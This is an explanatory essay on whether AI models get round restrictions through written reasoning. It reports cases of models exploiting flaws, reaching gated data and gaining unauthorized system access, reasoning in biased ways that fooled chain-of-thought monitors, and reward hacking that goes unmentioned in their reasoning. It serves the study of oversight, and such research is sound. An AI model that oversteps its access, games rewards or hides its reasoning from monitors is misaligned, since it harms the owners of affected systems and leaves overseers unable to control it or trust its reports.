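Models have also worked around restrictions on real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that should have required a token or a fee, or got around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. It has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

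These examples don't establish how often this happens or show how Claude arrived at each action. An agent constantly meets obstacles like limits on a fetching tool during training, so a way round them could easily be a stored response. Claude could also have found it after a few failed attempts.

The company considers these cases much less severe than four incidents it had analyzed in September, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic reports that each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which is enough time for many attempts. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried one way of getting what it needed, failed, and then found another.

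When Anthropic recreated that incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions about 30% of the time. In every case they first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems.

### Whether the stated reasons drive the action

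During the incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. If it acted because of this belief, evidence against the belief should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this by editing what the model had seen and restarting it from particular points in the record. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions didn't meaningfully change unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped.

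The original reasoning contains a similar sign. When Mythos 5 found evidence that it was on the real internet, it sometimes noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. Copies of the model shown the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. In such a case, the written reasoning still helps the model find its next step, but the passages about whether to continue have little influence.

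Other models responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realized the systems were real, but it continued in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

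Biased reasoning also weakens the case that a filter can inspect a search written out as text. Anthropic checked the incident records with monitors that read the models' reasoning. These monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because its reasoning led them, like the model, to treat the environment as simulated. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught these behaviors.

### Exploits that models use without mentioning them

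Evidence from reward hacking suggests that stopping a model from writing about a circumvention would not stop it from finding one, at least for simple exploits. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) trained models in six artificial environments where the prompt revealed which wrong answer would earn the reward. The models learned to use this exploit on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead.

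Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on the reasoning itself and was not part of any production model. During the run, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

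If there were 100 hacks at the start and the 26% increase is a good guide to their number, there were about 126 at the end. Silent hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. So although the model used far fewer of the telltale terms, the behavior they indicated probably didn't decline much.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which it hid the reasoning during training, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the decline in mentions. The quoted passage includes no such comparison for the hacking itself, so the pressure may not have caused the 26% increase.

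Neither result shows whether the silent exploits were stored responses or the product of hidden reasoning. Training in Chen and colleagues' experiment rewarded the same simple trick repeatedly, which is ideal for storing a response. But the written record would look the same if the model detected the giveaway, worked out within a forward pass that using it would earn reward, and left this out of its text. In Google's run, the model may have kept comparing the same options in fewer words, or repetition may have turned a choice it once wrote out into a stored response.

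The models in both studies were also still writing text. Even when that text never mentions an exploit, writing it gives the network more forward passes in which to compute, so leaving the exploit out doesn't establish that the model acted in a single step. To find out whether it did, experimenters would have to change what the exploit leads to and see whether the model still uses it, or alter the model's activations, as they have done with networks that play games.

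### The comparison that is missing

A more direct test would place a restriction in a model's way and compare what it does on the same tasks with and without written reasoning. No published experiment appears to have done this. OpenAI's tests of what a model does after being blocked come close, but the rates it reports are for maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI also ran Astra with reasoning switched off, but to measure which tasks it could complete. The studies of no-reasoning time horizons also measured task completion. Some of those studies included questions about scheming, but answering a question about scheming is different from getting past a restriction during a task.

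The experiment would also have to control how many times the model can act, because the model can search by retrying instead of by writing out its reasoning.

| | One action | Repeated actions |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | Stored responses and internal search | Also trial and error |
| Written reasoning | Also search in text | All of these |

If circumventions were as common in the top left cell as in the others, removing written reasoning would not reduce them. If they appeared only in the right-hand column, limiting retries would help more than limiting reasoning.

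If a model gets round a restriction less often with its reasoning switched off, the result would be difficult to interpret, because the model may have become less able to do so rather than less inclined. Experimenters could check this by adding a version of each task in which the operators explicitly permit the same action. Suppose that with reasoning the model takes the action in 90% of permitted tasks and 9% of forbidden ones, and that without reasoning the figures are 30% and 3%. In both conditions the model would take the forbidden action a tenth as often as the permitted one, which would suggest that reasoning had added to its ability without changing its restraint. If the figures without reasoning were 30% and 15%, the model would take the forbidden action half as often as the permitted one, which would suggest that switching off reasoning had reduced its restraint as well as its ability.
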